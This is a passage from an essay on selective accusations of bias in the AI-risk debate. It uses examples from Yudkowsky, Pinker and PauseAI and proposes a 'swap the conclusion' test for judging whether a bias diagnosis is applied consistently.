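Researchers could measure how common selective charges are by drawing a random sample of articles about AI risk, recording every charge of bias, and noting whether the writer rejects the accused person's conclusion. Most writers probably do, because few people feel a need to explain why others believe something that seems obviously true. A more informative measure would be whether writers accept charges of bias against their opponents on less evidence than they require for charges against their own side.

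### When unequal treatment is fair

Yudkowsky saw the danger of his own subject. He warned that every true idea that makes you uncomfortable "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error". Roy-Stang and Davies give a reason to believe him when they note that researchers have named more than 200 biases. Suppose each of 200 biases has only a 2% chance of seeming to fit a particular opinion, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one seems to fit is:

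1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A critic who names a bias that fits an opinion has learned almost nothing about whether the opinion is correct, because a bias can fit a correct opinion too.

Yudkowsky thinks that knowing about biases can make people reason worse, because someone who looks for a newly learned bias only in opponents has gained another excuse not to change their mind. He recommends first showing that an opponent has the facts wrong, and asks why the psychology would matter if there are no factual errors. In his example, a reader can call a novel about an asteroid destroying civilization a symptom of the author's inability to cope with technology, but has to study astronomy to learn the chance of an asteroid strike.

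This advice is sound for people who can assess the facts, but it goes too far for those who can't and who treat other people's worry as evidence, because they need to know how much to trust that worry.

Someone accused of selective diagnosis can also reply that the evidence is stronger on one side. A teacher who marks twenty mistakes in one pupil's essay and two in another's may be fair, because the first pupil may have made more mistakes. Likewise, if the evidence that AI is dangerous were as strong as the evidence that smoking is, we would have much more reason to look for psychological causes of calm than of alarm.

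The reply works only if people can check the evidence without already accepting the diagnosis. The teacher can point to the misspelled words, and a colleague who dislikes the second pupil will see them too. A writer whose only reason for calling the public biased is that the risk is obviously tiny has no evidence of this kind.

### Swapping the conclusion

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a remedy for the errors that Lord and his colleagues had found in 1979. They got people to consider how things might look if the opposite were true, and this reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. We can adapt the idea to check a bias diagnosis:

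- Write down the evidence that people are biased, leaving out whether their conclusion is true.
- Keep that evidence, but swap the conclusion for one on which the accuser takes the opposite view.
- Ask whether the accuser would still call it bias. If not, the accuser has to give a reason for the difference that people on the other side could check.

People can accept some evidence of bias whatever they think about AI risk. For example, if an irrelevant number changed people's estimates of that risk, Pinker and PauseAI could both accept this as an error, and would do so just as readily if the question were about nuclear war.

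Pinker attributes belief in the danger of AI to availability bias. His evidence is that people judge disasters by how easily they can imagine them, that nobody can count how often civilization ends, and that prophets of doom look serious. The same points apply to nuclear war, which Pinker regards as a real and unsolved threat. People can imagine it just as vividly, nobody can replay history to count nuclear wars, and those who warn of it look serious too. Pinker is partly consistent, because he distrusts calculated probabilities of extreme wars and dislikes talk of doom about any threat. But he does not suggest that people believe in the danger of nuclear war because of a bias.

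Pinker gives his clearest reason for treating threats differently in the 2019 letter, where he wrote that 97% of climate scientists accept climate change, while most AI researchers dismiss the existential threat from AI. This is the kind of reason the check requires, since anyone can survey researchers. But it has weakened since then, because half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. That is far from the agreement on climate change, but it is hardly a dismissal. Pinker's diagnosis therefore depends on expert opinion and his arguments about the technology, and the psychology adds little to them.

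PauseAI's evidence of normalcy bias is that most people first respond to warnings about AI with ridicule or disbelief, much as people ignore warnings in disasters. But people can respond the same way to warnings about particle colliders. In 2003 the astrophysicist Martin Rees discussed the possibility that a collider experiment could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Someone who laughed at this and went back to work behaved just like someone who laughs at a warning about AI. If PauseAI would call the first person sensible and the second biased, it can't cite the laughter as evidence of bias.

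PauseAI could reply that many more experts in the field are worried about AI, which anyone can check. But people who laugh at the warning may not know this, and they need to hear about the experts before we can tell whether they dismiss it out of bias or lack of information. PauseAI could show half of a group the results of the AI Impacts survey and ask everyone to estimate the risk. If those who saw the results trusted the researchers but their estimates were still no higher than the others', normalcy bias would be a much better explanation of their calm.
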